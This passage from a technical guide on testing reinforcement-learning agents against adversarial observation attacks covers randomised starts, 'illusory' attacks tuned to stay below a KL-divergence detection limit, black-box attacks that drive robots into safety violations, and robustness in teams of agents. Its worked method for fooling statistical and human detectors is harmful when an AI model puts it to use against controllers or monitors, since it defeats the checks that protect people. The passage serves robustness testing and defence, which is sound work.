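A fixed starting state can hide the same problem. The Freeway agent needed no observations until Kaplowitz and colleagues randomised the start. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) found that even random changes to the environment's initial state considerably lowered agents' rewards on every layout tested. These changes affected the environment itself, so the agents did worse without being deceived. A tester should therefore measure the return from varied starts with accurate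 observations before adding an adversary.

### Attackers who avoid detection

In most tests, $B(s)$ is the only limit on the adversary. A real attacker may also need to avoid setting off an alarm. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, added a limit on how much the attack can change the distribution of the agent's records. If $\rho$ is that distribution without an attack and $\rho_{\text{attack}}$ is the distribution under attack, the adversary must satisfy

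$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\text{attack}}) \le \epsilon.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily statistical tests can distinguish two distributions. If it is zero, no detector that sees only the agent's record can do better than guessing.

Their simplest example lasts one step and has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Without an attack, the agent earns 1 on average. An adversary that always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the agent then sees the rarer state twice as often as it should. Over 30 episodes, it would expect about 10 reports of the rarer state and get about 20, a difference of nearly four standard deviations.

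To stay hidden, the adversary can lie every time in the rarer state and half the time in the commoner one. The two reports then appear with their usual frequencies, and the agent earns 1/6. (These returns follow if the right action earns 2 in the rarer state and 0.5 in the commoner one, and wrong actions earn nothing.)

Hidden attacks can also last many steps. On the toy road, if the adversary shifts every report by the same four cells, a car that starts in cell 1 and drives off the road appears to be driving normally from cell −3. If the car is equally likely to start in either cell, the adversary can report each starting cell as the other and then hold the error constant, so even the first reports keep their usual frequencies.

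Franzmeyer and colleagues tested larger attacks on four standard control tasks. A detector with a 3% false-alarm rate caught ordinary observation attacks almost every time but rarely caught attacks trained to stay hidden. Ten human participants also spotted the ordinary attacks, but their responses to hidden attacks did not differ significantly from their responses to unattacked videos. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

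The extra limit can only weaken an adversary, so a guarantee against every attack within $B(s)$ also covers the hidden ones within it. It is dangerous, however, to choose a small $B(s)$ on the assumption that a detector will catch anything larger. Defences also helped less against larger errors in these experiments. When the limit rose from 0.05 to 0.2, the average improvement in return under attack fell from 61% to 15% for smoothing and from 10% to 8% for adversarial training. A developer who relies on an alarm could include it in the game as an action that stops the episode safely but incurs a penalty, and then test the agent and its detector together.

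### Attackers with little information, and harm that the return misses

The worst-case adversary knows the agent's policy. This assumption may seem too pessimistic if the developer keeps the policy secret. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who had only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching task environment. The attacker had no access to the controller's network and couldn't test false observations on the controller beforehand.

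The attack was meant to cause safety violations, such as speeding or crossing a boundary. It was tested on five simulated tasks, each with three limits on the error, and caused more violations than random errors in 12 of the 15 cases. In 7 of those 12, it also did more harm than attacks with access to the controller's value functions. The attack worked about as well when it used recordings of a different controller for the same task, so keeping a controller secret is a poor reason to test it only against weak adversaries.

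The attack drove a small physical robot off its track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot never left the track in 5 runs with random errors of the same size or in 20 runs without an attack. The researchers altered the robot's processed observations directly, so the result doesn't show that someone could do the same by deceiving its camera.

An adversary can cause this kind of harm without lowering the ordinary return. In one driving task, the average safety cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93 while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. In a drone task, the return and the safety cost rose together as the permitted error grew. A robust value based on the task reward would not capture these violations, so a tester should include them in the reward or train a separate adversary to cause them.

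Total cost can also be misleading. In another drone task, large errors ended 94% of episodes early, which lowered total cost even though violations per step kept rising.

Fan and colleagues also tested existing defences. On a task where a car drives in a circle, adversarial training reduced the cost under random errors from 48 to between 0.1 and 15. Under their attack, the cost was still 65 to 72, compared with 97 for an undefended controller. On one drone task, the adversarially trained controllers did worse than the undefended one. Smoothness penalties reduced the cost on every task tested, but they also reduced the ordinary return.

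### Teams of agents

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on teams of agents that controlled robot hands, drones, traffic and power grids. The experiments tested 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment, some of which affected every agent slightly and others a single agent more strongly.

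Teams that performed well without disturbances also tended to cope with mild ones, but this relationship weakened as disturbances became more severe. Robustness to false observations was a poor guide to robustness against altered actions or a changed environment, as was robustness when every agent faced small errors to robustness when one agent faced large ones. Li, Mao and colleagues call these forms of robustness uncorrelated, although their statistical tests show only that the correlations are lower than those between similar disturbances. Either way, a team needs to be tested separately against each kind of attack it may face.

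They also measured resilience, the return a team earns after a disturbance ends, starting from the state the disturbance left it in. An SA-MDP test doesn't isolate resilience, because the adversary can keep falsifying observations until the episode ends. A tester can measure it by running the attack for a fixed time and then giving the agent accurate observations.

Training settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. The best settings for each task raised ordinary performance by an average of 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The recommended settings include early stopping, which saves the version of the team that scores best on all three measures combined. Selecting a version by its measured robustness favours versions that happen to do well against the disturbances used in the measurement, so the saved version needs testing against new adversaries.
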